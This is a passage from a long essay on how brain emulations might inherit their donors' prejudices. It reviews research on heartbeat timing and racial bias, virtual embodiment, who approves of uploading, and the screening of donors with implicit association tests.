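The brain's surroundings include the body, which constantly sends it signals. Pressure sensors in the arteries fire in a burst with each heartbeat. Their signals are strongest around systole, when the heart pushes blood out, and weakest during diastole, between beats.

*Cardiac afferent activity modulates the expression of racial stereotypes* (Azevedo, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2017) tested whether racial bias varies with the heartbeat. Thirty White volunteers saw a Black or White face for a fifth of a second, then a brief picture of a handgun or a tool. They had half a second to press the correct key. Using a heart monitor, the researchers timed each face to appear during either systole, when the heart contracts, or diastole, when it relaxes.

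At systole, when the heart contracts, the volunteers were worse at recognising tools after a Black face than after a White one, and better at recognising guns. The effect sizes were 1.54 standard deviations for tools and 0.92 for guns, and psychologists usually call 0.8 large. At diastole, when the heart relaxes, both were below 0.13. Further analysis suggested that the heartbeat strengthened the association between Black faces and guns but didn't change people's control over it.

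Thirty other volunteers played a game in which they had to decide quickly whether to shoot a man who might be armed. They shot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed White men at systole, with an effect size of 0.55, but not at diastole. The timing made no difference when the man had a gun.

A third group of thirty sorted pictures of fruit and sports equipment after seeing the faces. Black faces made sports equipment easier to recognise, in line with the stereotype of Black people as athletic, but the heartbeat had no effect on this.

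These samples are small and consist mostly of people in their early twenties, and effects as large as 1.54 often shrink in larger replications. The heartbeat's effect also varies with the stimulus. According to *I sync, therefore I am*, a 2026 review, people perceive pain, sound and touch less strongly at systole, but find emotional images more intense.

If the laboratory gave Maureen's copy an accurate simulated heart and sent its signals to the right neurons, any such rhythm in her reactions should carry over. The effect of leaving the heart out would be harder to predict. A brain model that never received the heart's signals would be in a state that none of the volunteers experienced, since even in diastole a living brain has just received a burst of signals and will soon receive another. We therefore can't assume that the copy's racial bias would stay as low as the volunteers' was in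 diastole. Azevedo and colleagues themselves warn against concluding that bias disappears between beats.

An operator could also change the copy's heart rate. In the experiments, a face counted as falling in systole if it appeared between 200 and 400 milliseconds after the electrical spike that marks a beat. At 60 beats a minute, that window takes up a fifth of the time. At 120 it would take up two-fifths, if its length stayed the same, so the copy would see twice as many faces during systole. This is only arithmetic, since the experiments compared moments within a heartbeat and didn't speed the heart up.

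Maureen's belief about older people and software has little to do with physical danger, so it is probably closer to the athletic stereotype than to the one about guns. Removing her heartbeat might not affect the belief, but the same change would matter more for a donor who was afraid of some group.

### A body of another colour

An emulation could have a body of any age, sex or colour. The closest evidence on how this might affect prejudice comes from virtual reality, where a headset and motion tracking can make a person feel that a virtual body is their own.

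*Putting yourself in the skin of a black avatar* (Peck, Seinfeld and colleagues, 2013) assigned 60 light-skinned women, in groups of 15, to a dark-skinned virtual body, a light-skinned one, a purple one or none. They spent 12 minutes in a virtual room with a mirror while Black and White characters walked past. They had taken the race test at least three days earlier, and when they took it again, the average score fell only in the group with dark-skinned bodies. The study included purple bodies to check whether any strange body would have the same effect.

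Members of the same team then looked for a lasting effect. In *Virtual Embodiment of White People in a Black Virtual Body*, Banakou, Hanumanthu and Slater (2016) had 60 White women follow a virtual tai chi teacher in one to three sessions. The women's average score beforehand was 0.59. A week after the last session, it was 0.36 for those given a Black virtual body and 0.60 for those given a White one. The difference of 0.24 is nearly 0.8 standard deviations, which is a large effect. A second experiment, with 30 women who were all given White bodies, showed that scores also tended to fall with more sessions whatever the body. The reason remains unclear.

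The researchers suggest that the illusion links the self to the other group. Most people think well of themselves, so some of those good associations spread to the group. If that is right, the effect should be stronger in people with higher self-esteem.

In *Virtual body ownership and its consequences for implicit racial bias*, Banakou, Beacco and colleagues (2020) mainly set out to vary the social setting. They gave 92 White women a Black or White virtual body and left them for three minutes on a virtual street, in a White crowd that was friendly, neutral or hostile. Participants with a Black body showed less implicit bias than those with a White body after the friendly or neutral crowd, but about as much after the hostile crowd, which scowled and moved away from them. The study also measured self-esteem, but the participants were too similar for a proper test.

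The virtual body didn't change what the women said about Black people. Their questionnaire scores before and after correlated at 0.86. But they had reported very little prejudice to begin with, so it couldn't have dropped much.

Other results are mixed. The 2016 paper describes an earlier experiment by Groom and colleagues in which White participants went through a virtual job interview. Those with a Black body showed more implicit bias afterward than those with a White body. *Behavioral and neurophysiological indices of the racial bias modulation after virtual embodiment* reports a fall in bias in a neutral scene and suggests that stressful settings explain the opposite results. *Virtual Reality and Implicit Bias* (2025) found no significant change in 164 Italian participants after they used a Black avatar.

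*Perspective matters* (Higgins, Alcock and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 12 studies of this kind and found contradictory results and inconsistent methods. Its two meta-analyses could include only four and five studies. *The use of virtual reality in studying prejudice and its reduction* (Tassinari, Aulbach and Jasinskaja-Lahti, 2022) reviewed 64 studies that used either a virtual body or contact with virtual characters. It described the method as promising but found that contact with virtual characters sometimes increases prejudice.

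A pleasant experience in the body of someone from another group probably lowers scores on the implicit test for a while. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the most striking results come from small groups of young women, and Mel Slater co-wrote all three papers that report them. None of the experiments measured how the women later treated a real person.

The women took the headset off after a few minutes and got their own bodies back, but an emulation might keep a virtual body for years. Over that time the effect could grow, or it could fade as the emulation got used to the body.

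An emulation might also avoid bodies that looked like those of groups it disliked. In *The influence of skin colour on the experience of ownership*, White participants took longer to feel that a black rubber hand was their own than a white one, and the delay was related to their implicit bias. A strongly prejudiced emulation might find such a body uncomfortable and ask for another, so the experience would go mainly to less prejudiced emulations, which needed it least.

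Maureen's copy might choose the body of a 30-year-old. If the team's explanation is right, this could strengthen the link between "young" and "me", which might not help older applicants. Her employer could give her the body of a 75-year-old instead. But if her colleagues then rolled their eyes whenever she opened the records software, the result with the hostile crowd suggests that any benefit could disappear.

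### From the hospital to a virtual office

Suppose the copy leaves Maureen's city to recruit staff in a virtual office. At the hospital, she saw frail older patients every day. In the office, everyone's body looks about thirty, and the only sign of a person's age is the date of birth on a form. The two sides of the dispute would predict different results on the age version of the implicit test.

| | If bias is mainly in the person | If bias is mainly in the situation |
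|---|---|---|
| The copy's average over many tests | Stays near Maureen's 0.4 | Moves towards the level that the office prompts |
| Differences between one test and the next | Mostly error | Partly a result of what the copy has just seen |
| Copies of two different donors in the same office | Stay as different as their donors | Become more alike |
| The copy's average if it returns to the hospital | Still near 0.4 | Goes back towards 0.4 |

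If the situation side is right, the office could lower or raise the copy's bias score. With no frail patients around, fewer things would prompt the thought that older people struggle. But if the office were full of jokes about people born before 1980, the score could rise.

Experiments on emulations could settle the question in a way that experiments on living people can't. An operator could start 200 copies from the same saved state, put 100 in the office and 100 in a virtual replica of the hospital, and test them all. The copies would start with identical lasting attitudes, so the clustering that Connor and Evers describe couldn't explain a difference between the two averages. If error gave individual scores a standard deviation of 0.3, a difference of 0.1 between the groups would probably be detectable. The operator would have to vary the order of the faces and words, because identical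 copies in identical conditions might give identical answers.

For now, the campus figures suggest that an ordinary change of surroundings would shift one person's average very little. The tai chi experiment found a difference of 0.24, which suggests that a more drastic change might shift it further. A virtual office could be either kind of change, depending on how it was designed.

The two sides should disagree less about explicit prejudice, because what people report is more stable over weeks and months. The copy would probably still say 80 out of 100 if asked on its first day how it felt about older workers. Whether it would say the same after decades depends on slower changes.

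The copy's treatment of applicants could change even if its mind didn't. If the office let the copy choose by general impression, without a scoring sheet like the hospital's, the copy might start favoring younger applicants in the first week.

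## Who would be scanned first, and how would their values differ from other people's?

Maureen would be an unusual first donor. People who have arranged to have their brains preserved after death are the nearest thing today to a queue for uploading. Most of them seem to be men, many of whom work with computers. If the first emulations came from this group, even perfect copies would have a different mix of values from humanity as a whole. Biologists call the lasting mark that a few starting individuals leave on their descendants a founder effect.

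A donor has to be willing, somebody has to pay for the scan, and the law has to allow a laboratory to take the brain. If investors fund the work, they will also want someone whose copies can earn money. These conditions don't all favour the same people.

### Who approves of uploading?

Some writers on the risks of advanced AI have worried that uploading would appeal mainly to callous people who want power. Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021), in *The dark path to eternal life*, tested this idea on 1,007 native English speakers recruited online.

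Participants rated how far they agreed with 27 statements that measure three antisocial traits: Machiavellianism (a cold, strategic readiness to manipulate people), psychopathy (callousness combined with impulsiveness) and narcissism (an inflated sense of one's own importance). They also said how disgusting they would find various experiences, and judged twelve dilemmas about harming one person to save others or to prevent worse suffering. The researchers scored people who accepted such harm as more utilitarian.

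Everyone then read a story about Henry Willington, a 42-year-old former professor who injects himself with microscopic machines. The machines copy his brain cells into a computer one at a time and take over their work. When they finish, his body collapses and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants answered nine questions about whether Henry had done the right thing.

| Trait | Correlation with approval of Henry's upload |
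|---|---|
| Utilitarian judgements | 0.26 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.18 |
| Psychopathy | 0.15 |
| Narcissism | −0.01 |
| Disgust at germs and dirt | −0.08 |
| Disgust at sexual matters | −0.32 |

The researchers preregistered a prediction that psychopathy would go with approval. In their planned statistical model, which allowed for disgust and utilitarian judgements, the link was weak, and it stopped being significant when they removed another link that the data hadn't supported. The model fitted better when they replaced psychopathy with Machiavellianism. Machiavellian participants approved more, partly because they were also more utilitarian. When the researchers put all three traits into one model, only Machiavellianism predicted approval. Its coefficient was 0.76 with the original questionnaire and 0.31 with a version they had adjusted to fit better.

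The study was preregistered, but its best-known result comes from the Machiavellianism model, which the researchers describe as exploratory. This means they thought of it after seeing the data. The contrast with psychopathy is also weaker than it sounds, because the two traits correlate at 0.53 and their simple correlations with approval are nearly the same.

A correlation of 0.18 is weak, since it accounts for only about 3 percent of the variation in approval. It could still matter if donors came from among the people who approve most. The most approving 1 percent would average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. Their Machiavellianism would then average about half a standard deviation above everyone else's (0.18 × 2.7). Roughly three in ten of them would still be less manipulative than the average person.

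The story may explain some of the link. Henry experiments on himself without waiting for permits, because they would take too long. A manipulative participant might like Henry because he ignores the rules.

In *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (2018), an earlier set of studies, Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues looked for links between six broad personality traits and approval of mind uploading among 160 visitors to a Finnish library. One of the traits was honesty-humility, which is low in people who manipulate others for gain. None of the six predicted approval. But a study of that size would miss a true correlation of 0.18 more than a third of the time, so it is only weak evidence against the later result.

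Machiavellianism isn't prejudice, in any case. A manipulative donor might be quite impartial about whom to manipulate.

### Disgust, religion and the fear of death

The strongest correlation in the table is with sexual disgust, and it has been documented for longer than the one with Machiavellianism. The 2018 paper covers four studies in which 952 people in the United States and Finland read versions of the same story. In every study, people who cared about purity, the idea that some acts are degrading even if they hurt nobody, condemned the upload more. Sexual disgust predicted condemnation in two of the studies. Fans of science fiction approved more. In the library experiment, it made no difference whether the scientist's mind went into a computer, an android, an artificial brain or a chimpanzee.

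The library visitors also completed a questionnaire on Schwartz's ten values. Only tradition predicted their attitudes, with more traditional people approving less, so willing donors would probably care less about tradition than most people do. The link disappeared once the researchers controlled for purity and other moral concerns, perhaps because those overlap with tradition. The study found no sign that willing donors would differ on universalism, the value closest to tolerance.

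Religious Americans condemned the upload more, but among Finns the effect of religion disappeared once the researchers accounted for moral concerns. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (2023) went back to the 1,007 participants from the Machiavellianism study. On a scale from 1 to 7, approval averaged 4.58 among people who thought death was the end, 4.21 among those who were unsure, and 3.91 among believers in an afterlife. People who felt their lives mattered in the larger scheme of things also approved slightly less (correlation of −0.19).

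Among 221 Finns in the 2018 paper, those who were more anxious about death approved of mind uploading slightly more, but the effect was no longer significant once the researchers added sexual disgust to the analysis.

These results describe donors who are less religious, less traditional and harder to disgust than average. They may well be more relaxed about other people's sex lives. We can't infer from this how they feel about older workers or ethnic minorities, which the approval studies don't cover.

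### Approving is not volunteering

All of these participants judged Henry, but nobody offered to scan them. A person can think that Henry did nothing wrong and still not want to be scanned.

Thornton, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *Our Futures in Mind Uploading*, asked 128 people whether they would upload their own minds. Participants spent an average of 71 minutes on a website that told the stories of two uploaded characters, using clips from a television drama and a video game. Afterwards, 38 percent said they would upload if their body were dying, compared with just over a quarter of 82 people surveyed in 2020. The samples are small, and without a control group the researchers couldn't tell how much the clips had swayed people. Participants ranked being there for loved ones as the most appealing benefit, and their greatest worry was mental abuse or torture.

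Saying yes to a hypothetical scan is easier than arranging one. Many people who are interested in cryonics, the practice of storing bodies or brains at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them, haven't done the paperwork. For *Comprehensive survey of United States internet users’ sentiments towards cryopreservation*, Gillett, Brame and Kendiorra (2021) questioned about 1,480 Americans recruited through Craigslist advertisements. Twenty percent said they were interested but hadn't signed up. Another 6 percent said they intended to have their bodies preserved, but 81 percent of those had done nothing formal about it, so only about 1 percent of the sample had taken any formal step.

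Even 1 percent seems high compared with the worldwide rate. Gillett and colleagues, who work for a foundation that promotes the field, put the number of living people who have made arrangements at about 3,100, or roughly four in every ten million. About 400 people were already in storage.

So few people get through that those who do could differ a great deal from the 38 percent who like the idea. In the Craigslist sample, men and people with high incomes for their age were somewhat more interested. People who wanted to live longer or see the future were also more interested, but fear of death made no difference.

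### The people on the lists

The most complete recent data on cryonics supporters come from a 2022 survey by Max Marty of 244 people, about 55 percent of whom had fully signed up. According to *13 Surprising Things We’ve Learned About Cryonicists*, a 2026 overview by the Cryonics Society, an advocacy group, 85 percent were men and the average age was 43. Computer science accounted for about 31 percent of their degrees. Nearly 94 percent lived in cities or suburbs, 37 percent were married, and just over half called themselves atheists. About a third leaned libertarian, almost as many were progressives or social democrats, and very few were conservatives.

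A 2021 survey of readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten, *interest in biostasis much more than you wanted to know*, found a similar pattern. Interest was higher among younger people, people without a religion, and those who worked with computers. Libertarians and liberals were the most supportive, and conservatives and members of the alt-right the least. The full write-up, *acx 2021 survey*, notes that the results reflect who reads that blog and chooses to answer questions about preservation. Marty also recruited largely through online communities, and many of his respondents described themselves as rationalists, a label common among the blog's readers. The two surveys may have reached some of the same people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

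If the first hundred donors came from this group, a stereotype common among software engineers would be much more likely to reach the first emulations than one common among farmers. The group's politics might make it warmer than average towards some minorities and colder towards, say, religious conservatives. But a person's political label is a poor guide to what they think of any particular group.

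People join these lists in middle age but go into storage when they die. A man who signed up at 43 and died at 85 would supply an 85-year-old's brain. The ability to overcome biased associations seems to decline with age, so his emulation might start out less able to overcome them than he was when he signed up.

Some potential donors also hold views from an earlier time. The first person to be cryopreserved was frozen in 1967 and is still in storage. An emulation of that person would have missed nearly sixty years of argument about race, sex and disability. However, such an emulation may never be possible, and the people with the most dated attitudes may be among the hardest to copy, because freezing a brain without enough protection forms ice crystals that damage its fine structure.

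### Who could pay, and whose brain could a laboratory take?

The Cryonics Institute in Michigan charges between $28,000 and $45,000 for preservation and has more than 250 people in storage, according to Costandi (2026), in *Afterlife*. In 2018, Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, paid a $10,000 deposit to become the 25th person on the waiting list of Nectome, a company that aims to preserve brains well enough for someone to digitise them later.

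Imaging one human brain would cost over $200 billion at the price per neuron that the Wellcome Trust estimated for a mouse brain. Prices would have to fall enormously before anyone did it, and the first scan would probably still need a government, a large company or a billionaire behind it. A billionaire might choose to be the donor, while a company would be more likely to choose somebody useful.

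The scan also destroys the brain, so scanning a healthy volunteer would kill them. It would be legally simplest to scan people who have already died. Hanson suggested in 1994 that many of the first uploads might be cryonics patients, if it were easier to get legal permission to dissect and experiment on their brains. He also suggested that patients might want to grant this permission in advance.

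However, nobody can record a dead donor's brain activity to help build the model, so a terminally ill patient who agreed to recordings in the last months of life would be a better subject technically. Such a patient might be recruited through a hospital and never have heard of cryonics.

The largest piece of human brain mapped so far, the cubic millimetre described earlier, came from a hospital patient. Costandi explains that the patient was having surgery for epilepsy, so supplying the tissue required no enthusiasm for uploading. If whole-brain donors also came through hospitals, their values might be closer to those of ordinary patients than to those of people on cryonics lists.

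Who is scanned first would depend partly on doctors. Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues recently surveyed more than 300 American physicians, and over a quarter thought it somewhat or very plausible that preservation could allow future revival. The physicians' median estimate of the chance that a brain preserved under the right conditions would keep enough information was 25.5 percent. A laboratory could probably find some hospitals willing to cooperate.

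### Whom would investors want?

Hanson expects many uploads to start life in debt, because they would have to borrow the money for their hardware. Lenders would look for the few capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", because they would be the most likely to repay. "Extreme" here means being willing to work for very low wages and to think life worth living even when it is hard.

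In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) predicts that the first people scanned will be those at the peak of their careers, whose copies could presumably start work at once. Later scans will be of young people, who are better at learning. He expects competition to make emulations about as elite as billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. He also expects the successful ones to be smart, conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable, and to be married and religious more often than people are today, because he considers such people more productive.

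Investors would want religious, married people, but over half of the cryonics supporters in the 2022 survey were atheists and most weren't married. If only supporters volunteered, investors would have to choose from them. A company could also recruit donors who had never thought about uploading by offering, for example, a dying accountant's family a few million dollars. The views of today's enthusiasts would matter less as these payments rose.

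Maureen, at 58, is closer to Hanson's career-peak donor than to the young donors who come later. A 25-year-old donor would have fewer skills but would probably be better able to overcome biased associations. Young donors would also have grown up in a different period and might have prejudices about different groups.

These sponsors would mostly choose people for their ability, not their tolerance, although they could try to select for both.

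### Would abler donors be less prejudiced?

Suppose that people who do better on tests of mental ability report slightly less prejudice, and that the correlation is −0.2. That figure is an assumption, chosen to show what a weak relationship would do under very strong selection. Suppose also that sponsors scan the 1,000 ablest people out of 8 billion. (Hanson expects 1,000 clans to earn most of the wages.)

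The selected fraction is:

p = 1,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 0.000000125

If ability follows a bell curve, the cut-off c for that fraction is about 5.16 standard deviations above the mean. The average of everyone above the cut-off is the height of the curve at c, written φ(c), divided by p:

donors' mean ability = φ(c) / p ≈ 5.3

Multiplying by the correlation gives the donors' expected level of prejudice, measured in standard deviations from the human average:

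donors' mean prejudice = −0.2 × 5.3 ≈ −1.1

That is a large drop. But a correlation of −0.2 leaves 96 percent of the variation in prejudice unexplained, so the donors would differ from one another almost as much as other people do:

spread among donors = √(1 − 0.2²) ≈ 0.98

A donor would have to be about 1.1 of these spreads (1.1/0.98) above the group's mean to be as prejudiced as the average person. About 14 percent of a bell curve lies beyond that point, so about 140 of the thousand ablest people on Earth would be more prejudiced than the average person. The most prejudiced of them would probably be about two standard deviations above the human average, or more prejudiced than roughly 98 percent of people.

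Other assumptions give quite different answers.

| Assumption | Donors' mean prejudice | Share above the human average |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of −0.2, top 1,000 of 8 billion | −1.1 | 14% |
| Correlation of −0.1 | −0.5 | 30% |
| Correlation of −0.3 | −1.6 | 5% |
| As in the top row, but ability beyond 2 standard deviations makes no further difference | −0.4 | 34% |
| As in the top row, but sponsors can choose only from the 3,100 people signed up for cryonics | −0.2 | 41% |

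The biggest assumption is that prejudice keeps falling in a straight line as ability rises, even at the far end of the scale. A study of 10,000 people would include about 13 who were more than three standard deviations above average in ability, and almost certainly nobody at five. Ordinary tests also can't rank people that finely. If prejudice stopped falling at two standard deviations, most of the benefit would disappear.

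The last row shows how much the pool of volunteers matters. It assumes that people on the cryonics lists have average ability and prejudice, which is probably wrong, but the point doesn't depend on it. Choosing 1,000 people out of 3,100 is mild selection. If 38 percent of humanity really volunteered, the sponsors would have about 3 billion people to choose from, and the result would be almost the same as in the top row.

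Sponsors also can't see ability directly, only careers, which also depend on luck, health and family money. Suppose career success correlates with ability at 0.5 and is related to prejudice only through ability. The 1,000 most successful people would then average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean in ability, and the expected fall in prejudice would halve to about 0.5 standard deviations.

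The calculation covers only explicit prejudice, and more able people may be better at recognizing which answers look bad. If that explained part of the correlation, the donors' real attitudes would have improved less than their scores.

A single prejudice score depends on which groups the questionnaire includes. A brilliant donor might give immigrants and gay people 85 on the feeling thermometer, but give evangelical Christians and people who left school at sixteen only 35. A questionnaire that covered only immigrants and gay people would make this donor look very tolerant.

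## Could donors be screened for good values?

Ability doesn't reliably predict tolerance, so a sponsor who wanted tolerant donors would have to screen for tolerance directly. Feygin and colleagues make the one detailed proposal for choosing donors by character. They expect the first emulation to become far more intelligent than any human, and they compare choosing its donor to deciding what sort of god to have.

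### Astronauts, judges and genome donors

Feygin and colleagues look at how people have filled other unusual roles. From writing on the US Supreme Court they take competence, impartiality, empathy and wisdom as desirable qualities. They reject a popular vote, which they think may work for choosing a president because other institutions limit a president's power. NASA's early astronauts were volunteers who spent about 570 hours in classes during their first year. Feygin and colleagues also want a long training period, mainly so that the staff get to know the candidates and the candidates have time to back out. The Human Genome Project barred its laboratory staff from donating DNA in case they felt pressured to, and Feygin and colleagues would bar the research team and their families for the same reason.

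For Feygin and colleagues, the ideal donor has been satisfied with life for a long time. The research they cite links such satisfaction to valuing achievement, stimulation and self-direction, and links valuing tradition to lower satisfaction. They therefore prefer people who care about those first three values and care little about tradition or power. They also want donors to value universalism and benevolence, to give the emulation a sense of justice, and to be friendly, charitable and averse to conflict.

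They exclude anyone under 21 or over 65, anyone with a brain injury or dementia, anyone convicted of a violent crime, and people with certain diagnoses, among them schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and antisocial personality disorder. The rest go through three stages:

1. The project advertises as widely as it can afford to, then collects basic facts and a short essay on why each applicant wants to be uploaded.
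2. Applicants take tests of personality, values and intelligence, which are tedious on purpose so that the half-hearted drop out.
3. The remaining candidates move in with one another and the researchers for as long as the money lasts.

No stage measures prejudice. The second stage would show something about a person's general outlook, because universalism includes tolerance, but Maureen would do well on it. She ranks universalism and benevolence first and tradition near the bottom, and at 58 she is under the age limit. The shared house comes closer to measuring prejudice, because people from different backgrounds would have to get along in it. It might reveal how Maureen treats foreigners, but it would be less likely to reveal what she thinks of a 67-year-old using new software, since no candidate would be over 65.

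### How precise is one person's score?

A laboratory could add the implicit association test to the second stage. In *The individual-level precision of implicit measures*, Cummins and Hussey (2025) estimated the margin of error around individual scores on six implicit measures. They randomly resampled each person's responses 2,000 times and recalculated the score each time. If the recalculated scores varied widely, the original score was imprecise.

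The implicit association test did best of the six. Even so, a score of 0 on the race version had a 95 percent interval from −0.38 to 0.38. A score of 0.35, which the public test website used to call moderate bias, had an interval from 0.02 to 0.68. Maureen's score of 0.4 on the age version probably has an interval about as wide.

This method captures only the noise within one sitting. An older formula also allows for changes from one day to another. It uses the spread of scores across people, SD, and the test-retest correlation, r:

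standard error = SD × √(1 − r)

With an SD of 0.4 and a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is 0.28, and Maureen's interval runs from about −0.15 to 0.95. The laboratory could narrow the interval by testing her on ten separate days. If the errors were independent, the standard error of her average would be 0.28/√10, or 0.09, and the interval would run from 0.22 to 0.58. That would be enough to say that she favours the young on this test.

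### From a score to behaviour

Even a precise score would be of little use if it didn't predict how Maureen treats people. *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues, 2013) combined results from 86 samples. On average, implicit tests correlated with measures of discrimination at 0.14, and explicit measures at 0.12. The highest correlation, 0.42, was with brain activity, which the researchers don't consider discrimination. They strongly advise against assuming that a person's score reflects a propensity to discriminate.

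Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek (2015), in *Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test*, objected that this average includes correlations nobody had expected to find, such as between the race test and people's treatment of White people. Under stricter rules for inclusion, the average for race rises to about 0.20. Oswald's team replied in *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* that the test predicts poorly in every such review.

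The largest of these reviews is Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues (2018), *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior*, which covers 217 research reports and 36,071 people. The average correlation between test and behaviour was 0.10, and the researchers expect results in this field to range from −0.14 to 0.32. The typical study had only 40 participants. In the 13 studies that met all of the review's criteria for good design, the average was 0.37. That figure is encouraging but probably too high, because one criterion was that the study's summary had to present the link between test and behaviour as its main subject. Kurdi and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers may have given it that prominence only after finding a link.

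Age prejudice like Maureen's may be especially hard to predict. *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures* reports a correlation of 0.04 between scores on the age version of the test and the outcomes they were meant to predict. The correlation was 0.08 for a variant that measures attitudes toward one group at a time.

Schimmack (2021), in *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests*, goes further than most critics and finds no support for the claim that the tests usefully improve predictions based on self-reports. The test's developers still defend it as a measure of groups, but they largely agree with critics about its use on individuals. Greenwald and colleagues call it "problematic" to use the test to classify people as likely to discriminate.

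### A thousand applicants

Suppose 1,000 people apply, and 100 of them would discriminate seriously if they had power over others. A good screening test might catch 80 of those 100 and wrongly reject 20 percent of the other 900, or 180 people. It would then reject 260 people, more than two-thirds of them unfairly, and 20 of the 740 who passed would be serious discriminators.

No existing test of prejudice is known to be that good. The table compares a test of that quality with tests that reject the same number of people but have the correlations between scores and behaviour that Kurdi and colleagues found. It assumes that scores and behaviour both follow a bell curve.

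| How the laboratory rejects 260 people | Serious discriminators rejected | Fair people rejected | Serious discriminators among the 740 who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test with the error rates above | 80 | 180 | 20 (2.7%) |
| Test that correlates with behaviour at 0.37 | 50 | 210 | 50 (6.8%) |
| Test that correlates with behaviour at 0.10 | 32 | 228 | 68 (9.2%) |
| Drawing lots | 26 | 234 | 74 (10%) |

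At the average correlation, the test is barely better than a lottery. This somewhat understates how well the test works, because most of the studies measured behaviour crudely, and noise in the behaviour scores lowers the correlation. If half of the variation in those scores were noise, a measured correlation of 0.10 would mean a true correlation of 0.14, which would improve the third row only slightly.

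A weak test can still do some good across many people. Using Oswald's figure for race, Greenwald and colleagues calculate that if every police officer in New York scored one standard deviation below the average on the race test instead of one above it, the gap between stops of Black and White people would shrink by nearly 10,000 a year. A sponsor choosing hundreds of donors might therefore get a slightly fairer population by screening them, though it would learn very little about Maureen from the same test.

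### Passing the test without being tolerant

Repeating the test makes a score more precise, but it also lets the applicant practise. According to *The Effect of Implicitly Incentivized Faking on Explicit and Implicit Measures*, people can hardly ever fake the test on their first try. They get better at faking it once they know the format, and better still if someone teaches them a strategy. One strategy is to slow down in the half they find easy, which makes their response times in the two halves more alike.

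Some faking can be detected. Röhner, Holden and Schütz (2022), in *IAT faking indices revisited*, reanalysed data from 750 people who had taken an IAT about extraversion, some of them faking. Many of those trying for a low score could be identified because they slowed down in one half of the test. But *Lying on the Dissection Table* reports that the most useful clues depend on whether people are faking a high score or a low one. A laboratory would also risk rejecting honest applicants who were merely slow.

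Questionnaires are much easier to fake, though researchers disagree about how much this matters. In *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* (2009), Greenwald, Poehlman and colleagues found that self-reports predicted behaviour less well on socially sensitive topics, where people may want to make a good impression. Kurdi and colleagues, with far more data on prejudice, did not find this pattern. Both results are weak evidence about would-be donors, because the participants in most of these studies had little to gain by lying, whereas Feygin and colleagues describe the prize for their winner as a form of immortality.

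Strict selection makes the problem worse because it favors applicants who are good at telling examiners what they want to hear, as well as those who are tolerant. Suppose that 70 percent of the variation in a questionnaire score comes from real tolerance and 30 percent from an unrelated skill at sounding tolerant. The top 1 percent of applicants would score an average of about 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. They would average about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean in tolerance (2.67 × √0.7) and about 1.5 in skill at sounding tolerant (2.67 × √0.3).

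Feygin and colleagues hope the shared house will get past this by showing them the candidates as they naturally are. Good behavior would be harder to fake over months of observation than on a questionnaire, but the candidates would know who was watching and why, and a manipulative person might do rather well. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long term risks from malevolent actors*, want researchers to develop tests for malevolent traits that people can't manipulate, and they name brain emulation among the technologies that malevolent people could misuse. Those tests would look for cruelty and callousness, so Maureen, who has neither, would pass them.

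Her employment record might be a better guide than any of this, because she made those decisions before she had any reason to impress a laboratory. Suppose that she has filled 120 places on the software course, that half of the eligible staff were over fifty, and that she gave them 12 of the places. If age had made no difference, she would have given them about 60, and chance would rarely move that number by more than 11. Someone would have to check whether older staff asked for places less often, but a gap of 48 is far stronger evidence than a score of 0.4. Most applicants, however, have no record of so many comparable decisions.

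Some of these difficulties would disappear if the laboratory screened the emulations instead of the donors. It could start a hundred copies of Maureen from one saved state, give each the test for the first time, and average the results. This would remove much of the noise without giving any copy practice. Better still, it could skip the test and give each copy job applications that differed only in the applicant's age. Passing influences on Maureen on the day of the scan would still affect the results, because every copy would share them. A larger drawback is that the scan would already have killed Maureen. If the laboratory then rejected her, it would have to decide what to do with the copies.

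### Whose good values?

Screening assumes that the examiners know which values to look for. Feygin and colleagues say that humanity should set aside its cultural differences and choose together, but they don't describe a procedure for doing so. If nobody provides one, whoever is paying will probably make the choice.

Feygin and colleagues mark tradition down as a value because it is linked with lower satisfaction. That is a reason to think that traditional people are less happy, but not that they treat others worse. Many cultures and religions would count respect for custom among the highest virtues. Feygin and colleagues also want donors from many cultures, partly because people should find it easier to accept an emulation that speaks like them and knows their traditions. That aim conflicts with marking tradition down, because a volunteer from a devout community who cares little about tradition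 might know its customs well, but the neighbours might not regard that person's emulation as one of their own.

Excluding donors with certain diagnoses raises a similar problem. American psychiatrists classified homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973. A panel applying such a rule in 1960 could have turned away gay volunteers and accepted people who thought homosexuality was a sickness, all while believing it was following medical science. The preference for donors who avoid conflict might also have counted against anyone who had joined a sit-in at a segregated lunch counter.

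Requirements that seem neutral can have the same effect. When NASA picked its first astronauts in 1959, it considered only military test pilots. The American armed forces trained no women as pilots at the time, so the requirement excluded women whether or not anyone on the selection panel was prejudiced against them. All seven astronauts chosen were white men.

These examples don't show that a panel is worse than no panel. A donor picked at random in 1960 America would probably have shared the common prejudices of the time too. A panel can at least reject someone unusually hostile by the standards of its day. But it can't be expected to notice a prejudice its own members share, and if it treats dissent from their views as a defect, it may reject the few candidates who are free of that prejudice.

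### One donor or many?

Feygin and colleagues hope to upload several people in the first round, both for public acceptance and so that the donors could support one another through an experience that nobody else has had. They raise the idea of spreading the risk of a bad choice only later. There they suggest uploading a team of AI safety researchers together in case one of the emulations behaves badly, though a team drawn from a single profession would not be very diverse.

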